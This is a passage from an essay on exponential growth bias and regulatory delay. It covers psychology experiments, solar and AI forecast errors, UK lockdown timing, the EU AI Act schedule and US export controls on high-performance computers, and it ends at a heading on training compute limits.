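Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff, also economists, proposed a mixture of exponential and linear belief:

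belief = w × K(1 + g)^t + (1 − w) × K(1 + g × t)

A person with w = 1 is accurate. A person with w = 0 expects linear growth.

For the Swiss fast-growth question, Stango and Zinman's version with b = 0.4 gives a believed number of cases of 974 × 1.26^(0.4 × 30) = 974 × 1.26^12, or about 15,600. The growth-rate group's median answer was close to this, at 15,000, so the typical student in that group answered as if cases had grown on only 12 of the 30 days.

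The next table fits both one-parameter models to the two median answers from the growth-rate group.

| | 26% a day | 9% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 999,253 | 12,923 |
| Straight-line answer | 8,571 | 3,604 |
| Median answer | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| b that fits the median | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| w that fits the median | 0.006 | 0.15 |

Both parameters change when growth speeds up. At the higher growth rate, the medians moved closer to a straight line, relative to the truth. A correction factor estimated for slow growth, such as interest on savings, would therefore be too small for something that doubles every few days.

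The two models also describe different mistakes. Someone whose b is below 1 still expects exponential growth, but with a doubling time of T/b instead of T. If a technology doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold during a two-year response delay, but an official with b = 0.4 would expect it to grow only 2^1.6, or about threefold. In Levy and Tasoff's model, an official with a small w expects nearly linear growth at first. If he makes another nearly linear forecast a year later from the higher level, it will also be too low.

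The common claim that people "think linearly" is only roughly right. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*, reported that in the 1975 results b was typically below 0.2 and a was 1 or a little more. (They applied a to the growth factor at each step instead of to the starting level, which makes no difference when a is exactly 1.) With b = 0.2, a person in the Swiss example would expect about 3,900 cases, less than half the straight-line answer. Levy and Tasoff's mixture can never fall below the straight line, so it cannot produce this answer.

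Psychologists have also disagreed about which curve people have in mind. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, defended the view that people correctly see a series as exponential but misjudge its parameters. His opponent, Jones, favoured a polynomial, in which a quantity grows as a fixed power of time. Keren conceded that the mental calculations behind the error remained unclear. Which view is right would affect the remedy, since people who already picture the right kind of curve need only a better estimate of how fast it grows.

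### Slowing down, and asking when

Policymakers can more often slow exponential growth, with some drawbacks, than stop it. Schonger and Sele therefore asked students how many infections the country would avoid in 30 days if hand-washing and social distancing slowed the spread. One group was told that daily growth would fall from 26 to 9 percent, and another was told the equivalent, that the doubling time would lengthen from three days to eight. The correct answer is about 985,000. The median answer was 8,600 in the growth-rate group, where 94 percent of students underestimated the benefit, and 82,000 in the doubling-time group, where 87 percent did.

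These answers were worse than expected from the students' other mistakes. A consistent student would subtract her estimate for slow growth from her estimate for fast growth. In the growth-rate group, 23 percent did so, and three-quarters of the rest gave a smaller number than their own estimates implied. In the doubling-time group, 15 percent did so, and two-thirds of the rest gave too small a number.

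Students' answers about slowing growth were much closer to the difference between their own two estimates of the outcomes when they made those estimates first. When the question about slowing growth came first, the fitted answer was 0.37 times that difference in the growth-rate group and 0.14 times in the doubling-time group. When it came after the estimates, the figures were 0.69 and 0.81. These fits exclude students whose answers contradicted one another. An official who has to write down what happens with and without a measure is therefore likely to value it more accurately than one who guesses its benefit directly, though the value will still be too low if both estimates are biased.

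In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) report that most of the error disappeared when two more groups of students were instead asked how long it would take to reach one million infections. The experiment's four groups had 459 students in total.

| Question | Correct answer | Median, told growth rate | Median, told doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
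| Cases in 30 days, fast growth | about 1 million | 15,000 | 256,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | about 985,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |
| Days to 1 million, fast growth | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Days gained by slowing growth | about 50 | 60 | 50 |

Many people still got the time wrong. In the growth-rate group, 42 percent overestimated how long it would take to reach a million infections, compared with 21 percent in the doubling-time group. But the errors were no longer overwhelmingly in one direction.

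These results also count against the possibility that the students understood the arithmetic but gave low case numbers because they expected the epidemic to slow by itself, as epidemics do. In that case they should also have expected a million infections to take much longer than 30 days. Schonger and Sele assigned students to the groups at random, so a difference in outlook can't easily explain why one group was right about the date while another was wrong about the number by a factor of more than 60.

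Other ways of presenting growth help too. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found much less error when they showed people a falling series instead of a rising one. Even then, only about a quarter of the participants who saw numbers extended the series correctly. A planner could use a falling series by giving the land available per person instead of the number of people per square kilometre.

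Policymakers usually hear about AI trends in one of the forms that people are less likely to misjudge. METR reports a doubling time, and many forecasts estimate when a system will be able to do something. A minister who hears that the time horizon doubles every four months is better placed to understand the trend than one who hears that it grows by 19 percent a month, although the two statements are equivalent.

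### Whether correcting the error changes support for action

If people oppose precautions because they underestimate growth, correcting their estimates should increase support. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) tested this in three studies of American internet users in the second half of March 2020.

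Participants in the first study guessed the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the period by 46 percent on average. Their guesses rose in a nearly straight line, while the actual cases followed a curve. The cases had already occurred, so doubts about the future could not have caused the error. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, though a correlation with ideology doesn't show that he caused it.

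In the second study, some participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine linear growth and that US cases were doubling every three days. They estimated the growth more accurately than a control group and were more supportive of social distancing.

In the third study, participants estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead. Everyone learned the current number and that it doubled every three days. One group estimated the final number directly. The other first estimated the number at four intermediate points, three days apart, so that each step was a single doubling. The second group's final estimates were 2.7 times as high, and its members gave more support to distancing and a lockdown. Statistical analysis suggested that the higher estimates accounted for the greater support.

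This is the most direct evidence that exponential growth bias affects political opinion, but it is fairly limited. The two differences in support were statistically significant, though not by much (p = 0.019 and 0.024). Lammers and colleagues measured what people said they supported, not whether they stayed at home. The threat they studied was also already killing people and filling the news, which they suggested might explain why brief instructions worked when earlier researchers had found the bias hard to correct. A technology whose harms lie in the future might not hold people's attention as well.

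The wider literature is small. Berg, Lungu and colleagues (2022), in *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, searched five databases and found about a dozen suitable studies of the bias in epidemics, which were too different to pool statistically. People also can't be counted on to seek help. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, offered to sell participants help with the arithmetic and found that the amount they would pay was only weakly related to how much the help would improve their answers.

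A warning can also increase support for precautions without improving judgement. The warning in the second study was accurate in March 2020, but the same warning about a technology whose growth was about to flatten would make people's forecasts worse and increase their support for unnecessary precautions.

### Official forecasts of solar power

Berg and colleagues cite studies that found the bias even among people with an advanced mathematical education. But a forecasting agency relies on models and spreadsheets, which are not subject to this bias, so its errors need another explanation.

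Solar power is the standard example. In 2009 the world had about 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the International Energy Agency expected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The Economist reported in June 2024 that the world passed that figure in 2016 and had 1,419 gigawatts by the end of 2023. Even Greenpeace's forecast of 921 gigawatts by 2030 was too low.

The IEA's figures imply a doubling time of about six years, but the actual doubling time from 2009 to 2023 was under two and a half. In Stango and Zinman's model, the ratio between the two gives a b of about 0.4, which happens to match the median for Swiss students who were told the growth rate.

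The resemblance between the numbers is a coincidence, and the causes were probably different. The IEA's central scenario in 2009 assumed that governments would add no new policies, and the agency has long maintained that its scenarios are not predictions. Governments then subsidised solar panels heavily, and manufacturers, especially in China, cut their prices. Such surprises could explain a single large miss. But the energy researcher Auke Hoekstra compared successive editions of the IEA's outlook and found that each projected roughly flat yearly installations, while actual installations kept rising. Flat yearly installations mean linear growth in total capacity. The agency's staff could calculate compound growth, but they kept adopting assumptions that ruled it out.

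A government relying on the forecast faces much the same error whatever the cause, but the remedy depends heavily on the cause. A lesson in compound interest would not have helped the IEA, though comparing its past scenarios with the results might have.

### Forecasts of AI

Forecasters have also underestimated AI progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists from several fields gave an 8.6 percent chance. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the specialists 24.6 percent. In 2026 the Institute concluded from newer benchmark results that the median expert on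 its current panel was again substantially underestimating progress.

These are serious misses, but exponential growth bias probably did not cause them. Nobody had given the participants a doubling time to multiply out, and a medal is a threshold that a system either reaches or doesn't. The same participants were too optimistic about other technologies, which a general inability to imagine fast change would not explain. They expected green hydrogen to be cheaper by 2024 than it was, and they expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture more than they did.

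Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes AI systems automating AI research and becoming far more capable than people by the end of 2027. When Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland later graded its predictions for 2025, they estimated that measured progress had been roughly 65 percent as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, two years of progress in the scenario would take about three. The scenario's forecasts depended on accelerating growth, so a modest error in the assumed acceleration could shift them considerably. However, the grade covers only 2025, and METR's doubling times have shortened since.

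In 2023, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, gave a median date of around 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI. By July 2026, the median was August 2028. Some of this shift is to be expected because the event had not yet happened, so it need not mean that forecasters were repeatedly over-optimistic. Suppose they think the event has the same chance of happening each year if it has not happened already. The median date then always lies the same number of years ahead, so it moves one year later for every year that passes. The Metaculus date moved by less than the time that had passed.

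The question's wording may also have contributed to the later forecast. A single system must pass several tests to qualify, including a particular form of the Turing test and one that requires learning the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from limited play. Developers have little reason to build one system for that combination, so the forecast date can move later even as AI becomes more capable in every respect that matters for policy. During 2022, the same median had moved earlier by more than a decade, a much larger revision than the recent one.

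This record does not justify always adjusting forecasts upward or always adjusting them downward. Official and expert forecasts of solar power and AI benchmarks were much too low, while *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in its first year than occurred, and the tournament's participants were too optimistic about hydrogen. These cases are also not a fair sample of technologies. People remember solar power because it kept doubling, and few people collect old forecasts for technologies that stalled.

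### Doubting that doubling will continue

A low forecast can come from bad arithmetic or from an often reasonable belief that growth will slow. Psychologists have found that people "dampen" trends, expecting both rises and falls to be less steep than extrapolation would suggest. Nigel Harvey and Stian Reimers argued in 2013 that this habit may suit the real world, because much apparently exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve. Ge and colleagues understood doubling but had a similar reason for expecting AI progress to level off. Later results went against their forecast.

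Asking forecasters two separate questions can distinguish mistakes in arithmetic from doubts that a trend will continue. Suppose a capability doubles every four months. The first question is how much it will grow in two years if that continues. The answer is 2^6, or 64-fold, so anyone who says 10-fold has made a mistake in arithmetic. The second question is how likely the doubling time is to hold, and what the forecaster expects if it doesn't.

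Her doubts need to be quite specific to justify a low forecast. If she thinks growth is equally likely to stop today or continue unchanged, her average forecast is still 32.5-fold growth. To bring that average down to fourfold with the same two outcomes, she would have to put the chance of continued doubling at about 5 percent. A slowdown has a larger effect than an even chance of stopping. If the doubling time lengthened to eight months straight away, capability would grow only eightfold. A forecaster who expects a slowdown can point to evidence that others can check, such as a doubling time that has already begun to lengthen.

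## What a delay costs when capability doubles

Even a government with an accurate forecast needs time to act on it. The argument's third premise is that this response delay, L, does not shrink when a technology advances faster. If so, how much the delay matters depends on how many times capability doubles during it.

### The delay formula

Let C* be the level at which a technology becomes dangerous without a rule. Capability grows by a factor of 2^(L/T) during the delay, so for the rule to be in force at C*, officials must start when capability is only

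C* × 2^(−L/T)

If they wait until capability reaches C*, it will be 2^(L/T) times C* when the rule takes effect. The table gives both figures for a delay of 24 months. Its last two rows use METR's original and recent doubling times for the time horizon.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Growth during the delay | Level at which work must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1 | 2-fold | 50% of the dangerous level |
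| 12 months | 2 | 4-fold | 25% |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11-fold | 9% |
| 4 months | 6 | 64-fold | 1.6% |

With linear growth, a delay of a given length adds a fixed amount of capability. If a technology gains 10 units a year and becomes dangerous at 100, officials who need two years to act must start at 80. If it becomes dangerous at 1,000, they can wait until 980. If capability instead doubles every four months, they must start at 1.6 percent of the dangerous level, whether that level is 100 or 1,000.

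The growth in capability during a delay depends only on the ratio of the delay, L, to the doubling time, T. If capability doubles every four months, a government that takes 24 months to act faces 64-fold growth. Cutting the delay to 12 months would reduce this to eightfold, as would lengthening the doubling time to eight months while keeping the 24-month delay.

The formula assumes that the doubling time T stays constant. If T changes, the total number of doublings is the sum of the doublings in each period. Suppose officials expect capability to double every seven months and start work on a rule that takes 24 months, when capability is at 9 percent of the dangerous level. If the doubling time falls to four months halfway through, capability doubles 12/7 + 12/4 = 4.7 times and grows 26-fold instead of 11-fold. The rule then takes effect when capability is about 2.4 times the dangerous level.

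### Weak signals and errors about the danger

When a technology advances quickly, officials have to start work on a rule while the harm is still small. Suppose that losses from automated fraud rise in proportion to capability, that a country would find losses of $1 billion a year intolerable, and that a rule takes two years to make. Work must start when annual losses reach $500 million if capability doubles every 24 months, but at about $16 million if it doubles every four months. Few ministers would introduce a bill over losses that small. If the harm appears only above a threshold of capability, there may be no losses at all when work has to begin.

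According to the argument, this is why governments should act on weaker evidence. It is also why false alarms are hard to avoid. When a technology is at 1.6 percent of a dangerous level, it may not be clear whether it will keep doubling or stall at 5 percent.

If a government misjudges the dangerous level of capability by a factor of ten, the date when the technology reaches that level shifts by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 doublings. That is 13 months at a four-month doubling time, 23 months at seven, and more than six and a half years at 24. A government can therefore guard against a tenfold error in the fastest of these cases by starting 13 months earlier. Starting early does more harm if growth stalls below the dangerous level, because the rule then restricts people indefinitely for no benefit. Errors about dates also matter more when capability doubles faster. At a four-month doubling time,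 if a rule takes effect a year late, capability will be eight times what its drafters planned for.

### One week in March 2020

Epidemics are a good test of the formula because infections can double within days and researchers can estimate the effect of a delay. The UK government announced advisory restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March. A modeller's written statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) gives a doubling time of 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March. At that rate, a week's delay should have multiplied infections by a factor of 3.2 to 3.7 (2^(7/4.2) to 2^(7/3.7)).

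*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Arnold, Gilthorpe and colleagues, 2022) made nearly the same calculation for England. It estimated that confirmed cases multiplied by 1.21 a day at first, by 1.06 once the effects of social distancing became visible, and by 0.96 once the effects of lockdown did. In 100,000 simulations with both sets of measures introduced a week earlier, there were 74 percent fewer cases by 1 June. Introducing them two weeks earlier reduced cases by 93 percent.

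The formula gives the same answers. Growth by a factor of 1.21 a day multiplies cases by 3.8 in one week and 14.4 in two, so acting that much earlier would leave 26 percent and 7 percent of the cases. The simulation also assumes exponential growth, so this agreement is not independent evidence. It further assumes that people would have responded as strongly a week earlier, and that the same share of confirmed cases would have died. On those assumptions, 34,000 fewer people would have died, and the country would have needed 35 days of full lockdown instead of 69 to bring new cases down to the same level.

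A more detailed model gave a smaller effect. In *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) modelled age groups, hospitals and care homes in seven English regions. They estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600, with a 95 percent credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400. Locking down a week later would have raised them to 132,800. A week's delay thus multiplied deaths by 1.9 in the first comparison and 2.7 in the second, less than the simple formula implies. Care homes may account for some of the difference. Infections there caused 28 percent of deaths and kept rising after lockdown had reduced transmission elsewhere.

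These figures became contentious in November 2025. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* concluded that lockdown should have come a week earlier and that England would then have had about 23,000 fewer deaths by 1 July 2020. In her statement as the Inquiry's chair, *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, Hallett put the reduction at 48 percent.

In a letter of February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, Ed Humpherson, director general of the Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised the Inquiry's executive summary for claiming that modelling had "established" the figure. He had also confirmed with Neil Ferguson, whose evidence the Inquiry had used, that the model moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March a week earlier. Ben Connah replied for the Inquiry in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that "established"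 was too definitive, but that the Inquiry's finding on timing rested on all the evidence.

The result depends heavily on which measures the model moved. Arnold and colleagues estimate that cases grew 3.8-fold in the week removed by bringing everything forward, but only about 1.5-fold in the week removed by bringing forward the lockdown alone. Most of the benefit of moving everything would therefore have come from starting the voluntary measures earlier. This fits Hallett's view that the lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary if the restrictions of 16 March had come sooner.

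Wood, Wit and colleagues argue in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) that English infections were already falling before the lockdown of 23 March 2020. They worked backwards from the dates of deaths, using the distribution of times between infection and death. A survey that asked people with antibodies when their symptoms had begun produced a similar curve. Knock and colleagues' model had let contact rates change only in straight lines between 12 policy dates. When Wood and Wit let the rates vary more freely, that model also showed infections peaking before lockdown. They also changed several other settings, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the freer contact rates.

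Wood and colleagues repeated the reconstruction for ten countries. The turn in infections coincided with a full lockdown only twice, during Belgium's first lockdown and Italy's second. They also note that an Imperial College model had predicted about 35,000 first-wave deaths in Sweden under general social distancing without a lockdown, but fewer than 6,000 people died.

If Wood and colleagues are right about England, the lockdown order did not end exponential growth, and issuing it a week earlier would have saved fewer lives than the UK Covid-19 Inquiry believed. The delay formula would still apply to whatever did end the growth, such as the voluntary measures or people's own caution. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made waves of infection subside faster. The Inquiry rejected the criticism that the lockdown was wrong, finding that growth without it would have caused an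 unacceptable loss of life.

The models include infections and deaths but not the harm the measures did. Wood and colleagues estimate that Britain's interventions cost over ten times the £30,000 per year of life saved that the health service usually accepts for a medicine. Their estimate attributes £1 trillion of borrowing and lost activity to the measures, although the pandemic would have caused some of that loss anyway. Knock and colleagues add that an earlier lockdown could have led to a larger second wave unless the autumn measures had also come earlier.

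Results from other countries vary with how fast the virus was spreading. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, reports a German model in which moving social distancing by five days changed total cases at least threefold. Arnold and colleagues cite a simulation by Pei and colleagues of infections and travel across 3,142 United States counties, in which acting a week earlier prevented 54 percent of deaths by 3 May 2020. In the New York area, it prevented 86 percent. The national figure corresponds to a doubling time of about six days, and the New York figure to about two and a half days.

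Reviewers of the American work, in Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, objected that it attributed every change in behaviour to government measures, although people also make their own decisions. They doubted that the public would have complied as readily a week or two earlier, when the threat seemed smaller. The same doubt applies to early rules for any technology. A rule that takes effect before people see the danger may achieve less than it would later, so some of the time the formula counts as lost may be needed to persuade the public.

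### Where the time goes

In early 2020 Britain lost time both in noticing the problem and in deciding what to do. There was too little testing to show how far the virus had spread, and Hallett called February "a lost month". Scientific advisers also wanted comparable estimates from several independent groups before they confirmed a result. According to the statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, one group published its first estimate of the infection's fatality rate on 11 February, but the modelling committee's consensus statement did not report one until after 1 March. At the mid-March rate, infections would double nearly five times in nineteen days, growing about 27-fold. Independent checking is usually good practice, but the faster infections double, the more they grow while the checking is done.

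Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, divides the delay in governing robots that run on general AI models into three parts: the time it takes for the robots' effects to become visible, the time institutions then take to start a substantive response, and the time it takes for help to reach the affected workers. Liu does not count a public statement or a preliminary consultation as a substantive response.

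Regulators can be slow to notice a change even when official statistics are good. In Liu's example, robots take over transport inside a warehouse while people go on picking and packing. Nobody has lost a job, so employment figures show no change, although the work has changed considerably. A regulator may also respond quickly to the robots it knows about while most go unreported.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long it can take to decide on a law and carry it out. The European Commission was already paying attention to the problem in February 2020, when it published a white paper on AI, more than a year before it proposed the law.

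| Step | Date | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | 21 April 2021 | 0 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 39 |
| Bans on certain practices apply | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Original start of most high-risk duties | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| New start of those duties | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| New start for AI in products such as machinery | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

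The EU AI Act's high-risk duties cover uses such as screening job applicants. The EU postponed them in 2026, after the Commission argued that companies could not comply without technical standards that were running late. The duties will therefore apply to most high-risk systems 40 months after the act entered into force, slightly longer than the 39 months between its proposal and its entry into force.

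At METR's original seven-month doubling time, the time horizon would have grown about 48-fold in those 39 months. At the recent rate, the 16-month postponement adds four doublings, or 16-fold growth. But the harm from hiring software depends more on how many employers use it than on the longest task AI can complete. If use doubles every 28 months, as it recently has among US firms, it will grow by about half during the postponement. The same delay can matter a great deal for one risk and fairly little for another, so a government needs to know which quantity the harm depends on before it can say how late it is.

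### Pacing, entrenchment and evidence

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), a book he co-edited on the problem, Gary Marchant argued that law tends to assume a static society and that legislatures, agencies and courts were becoming slower to adjust. In the formula, L would then be rising while T falls. Larry Downes had written in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally.

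*The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) repeats the contrast for AI with a diagram of exponential capability and linear oversight. Oversight has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what would make its line straight or curved. The delay formula needs a weaker assumption, that L stays about the same when T falls, and people can check this against dates.

Governments can act very fast in an emergency. In March 2020, Britain went from Covid advice to a lockdown in a week, while the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act will take more than six years from proposal to application. But an emergency usually begins once the harm is visible, and by then there may be little time left to deal with a fast-growing problem.

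David Collingridge described a related difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can easily change a technology but cannot foresee its effects. Later they know the effects, but businesses, habits and infrastructure have formed around the technology and made it hard to change. This Collingridge dilemma can arise without exponential growth, as it did with cars, which became entrenched over decades. Rapid doubling shortens the period in which people know enough to act and can still do so easily, and it may eliminate that period.

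Collingridge recommended that governments make decisions that are easy to correct when they turn out to be wrong, and favor technologies that leave other options open, rather than try to predict better. This approach suits uncertain technologies well, as long as people can notice and correct mistakes before they become irreversible.

The International AI Safety Report, written by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in its first edition in January 2025 that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on limited evidence may adopt measures that prove ineffective or unnecessary. If they wait for stronger evidence, a sudden advance may leave society without protection. The report describes two partial remedies. Developers could commit in advance to precautions that take effect when new evidence of risk appears, or governments could require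 them to provide evidence of safety before release.

The evidence dilemma concerns how much proof a government should demand and, unlike Collingridge's dilemma, arises even if the technology never becomes entrenched. Waiting can be the right choice when it produces useful information. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that learning more before choosing an intervention sometimes gives the greatest expected benefit, but that an epidemic growing as fast as early Covid-19 leaves effectively no time to do so until other measures have suppressed transmission.

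Early, moderate measures can therefore be worth adopting because they give governments more time. Hallett argued that if the restrictions of 16 March had begun earlier, the government would at least have had time to find out whether they were working before it had to decide on a lockdown. A measure that lengthened a technology's doubling time from four months to eight would cut its growth during a 24-month delay from 64-fold to eightfold. It would also slow the benefits, and there may be no such measure, or none that rival developers would accept.

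### The case for a slower response

Some existing law already applies to new technologies. Fraud is illegal whether a person or a program writes the message, and a company that sells a dangerous product may owe damages even if no legislator foresaw it. Where such technology-neutral law covers a harm, a government can act without waiting for a new statute. This saved time in Britain's lockdown, when the government relied on existing public health legislation. Hallett credits that legislation with enabling rapid action, though relying on it also led to fragmented decisions, less parliamentary scrutiny and public confusion.

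Liu likewise finds that existing laws and standards deal with many of the physical dangers of robots. They still leave out other measures, such as regular public reports of where companies use robots and which tasks the robots have taken over. Liability is also limited, because claimants normally have to wait for an injury and then prove who caused it. No court can compensate anyone for ruin, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets and insurance.

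Early rules can also address the wrong risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified AI systems mainly by their intended use and had no separate duties for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the law was still under negotiation, and the final Act included a chapter on such models. If the EU had adopted the original text within a year, it would soon have had to rewrite it. Slow drafting made the law fit the technology better, which supports von Neumann's warning about first guesses.

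But a government can start preparing before it decides what a rule should say. It can build testing capacity, require developers to report accidents and give a regulator powers it may never use. These steps shorten the later delay and are useful under many different forecasts. In March 2020, Britain lacked both adequate testing and a plan for imposing or lifting a lockdown. It could have prepared both without knowing in advance how deadly the virus was.

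Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, sees the lag between new technology and its regulation less as a defect than as a protection for innovation. It gives people time to see that a product is useful before officials can restrict it. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), he argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that policies built around worst cases prevent many of the best outcomes. He thinks existing law, competition and public pressure can deal with most problems as they appear.

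The delay formula gives Thierer some support, because benefits can double as well as harms, and governments also take time to repeal bad rules. Suppose a country bans a harmless technology whose yearly benefits double every year elsewhere, and takes four years to lift the ban. By then its people are losing 16 times as much benefit per year as they were at the start. A government that counts only the growth in danger during a delay leaves out these growing losses.

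His approach works best when people can see a harm and reverse it with reasonable effort. Most consumer products meet these conditions, as does much of the hiring software covered by the rules the EU postponed, since an employer can reopen an application and a court can award damages. His approach offers much less protection against a capability that one person could use to cause a catastrophe, because the corrections he relies on would come after the damage.

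## What happens to fixed legal limits when computing power grows

A government can avoid some of the delay in responding to a new product by setting a measurable legal limit in advance, so that the rule applies the day the product appears. These limits often use computing power because officials can calculate it before anyone uses the product. But the limit stays the same while the technology changes.

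As products improve, more of them exceed a fixed limit. If the largest AI training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the largest run in two years will be about 20 times a limit set at the size of today's largest. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 27 months, far below a limit of 10^26.

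These two trends call for opposite changes to the limit. Raising it keeps the number of regulated products manageable but exempts products that are as dangerous as before. Lowering it holds the danger constant but means regulating more and more products. US officials faced this choice for over a decade when they controlled exports of fast computers.

### Export controls on high-performance computers

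The United States restricted exports of fast computers because they can help a country design nuclear weapons, break codes and manage a battlefield. The Commerce Department rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and exporters needed a licence to sell one above the limit. From 1996 the limit depended on the buyer's country. The most disputed limits were for "tier 3" countries, which included China, Russia, India and Pakistan.

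The table shows the limit for civilian buyers in those countries over time. It draws on the history in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and on records from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The 1992 and 1994 limits were set before the tiers existed. Until August 2000, military buyers in tier 3 faced a lower limit, which was 2,000 MTOPS in 1996.

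| Date | Limit | Main reason officials gave |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Starting definition |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | New technology and wider uses |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Machines this fast would be widely available by 1997 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Very rapid technological change |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Faster mass-market processors due within six months |
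| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Machines of 26,000 MTOPS due in early 2001 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | No meaningful standard for control remained |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Servers with 32 processors due in early 2002 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | New measure, and wide availability abroad |

From 1993 to 2002 the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every ten months. If it had stayed at its 1992 level of 195 MTOPS, exporters would have needed licences for ordinary office equipment. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, 30 to 60 times that level. But a machine of a given speed kept its military uses. The designers of the F-22 fighter had used a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and from 1994 exporters could sell a machine that fast without a licence.

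GAO objected that officials kept setting the limit according to which computers were on sale, without working out which were dangerous. Officials based the 1996 increase on a Stanford University study, which had concluded that controlling computers below 7,000 MTOPS would be too expensive and increasingly futile. Johnson (1998), testifying to the Senate for GAO in *Export Controls*, said that the study lacked evidence for this conclusion and had not examined how countries of concern could use the machines. GAO found that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. Licence applications fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in 1997, and Chinese buyers acquired 77 high-performance computers in 21 months without an individual licence. The Commerce Department replied that many military tasks ran well enough on computers whose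 spread nobody could control, and that hardware alone would not improve a country's weapons industry.

By 2000, buyers could also get around the limit by linking many unlicensed computers into a cluster. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from readily available parts had reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine, and called the control system ineffective. It also found that the president's justification for the August 2000 increase covered only 22 of 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit, although the law required him to address all of them. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) made a similar criticism of the next increase.

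Officials then raised the limit in anticipation of machines that did not arrive on time. In December 2001 the president's report named ten companies that would soon sell 32-processor servers. When GAO's auditors contacted the companies for *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making such a server. The State Department argued that clustering had made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis had concluded that a cluster did not match a single high-performance machine. Staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory had told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Even if buyers could evade the limit by clustering, doing so may therefore have required extra time and skilled labour.

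The MTOPS rating had also become a poor measure of performance. It depended mainly on a processor's clock speed and left out how quickly the machine fetched data from memory and how its parts were connected. By 1997 the rating could differ from delivered performance by a factor of two. In 2006 the government replaced it with weighted teraflops, which measure high-precision arithmetic in trillions of operations per second and give extra weight to the vector processors used in specialised supercomputers. The new measure distinguished those supercomputers from ordinary commercial machines more accurately.

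Even with a better measure of computing power, officials still had to decide where to set the limit. In *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006), GAO could not establish why they had chosen 0.75. Under that limit, 28 of the 29 computers that the Commerce Department had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a licence. The Defense Department answered that it was impossible to assess every military use because there were too many and computing changed too quickly, and that exported machines soon became obsolete. GAO replied that a computer too old for American forces could still be useful to another country's military.

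### Limits on training compute

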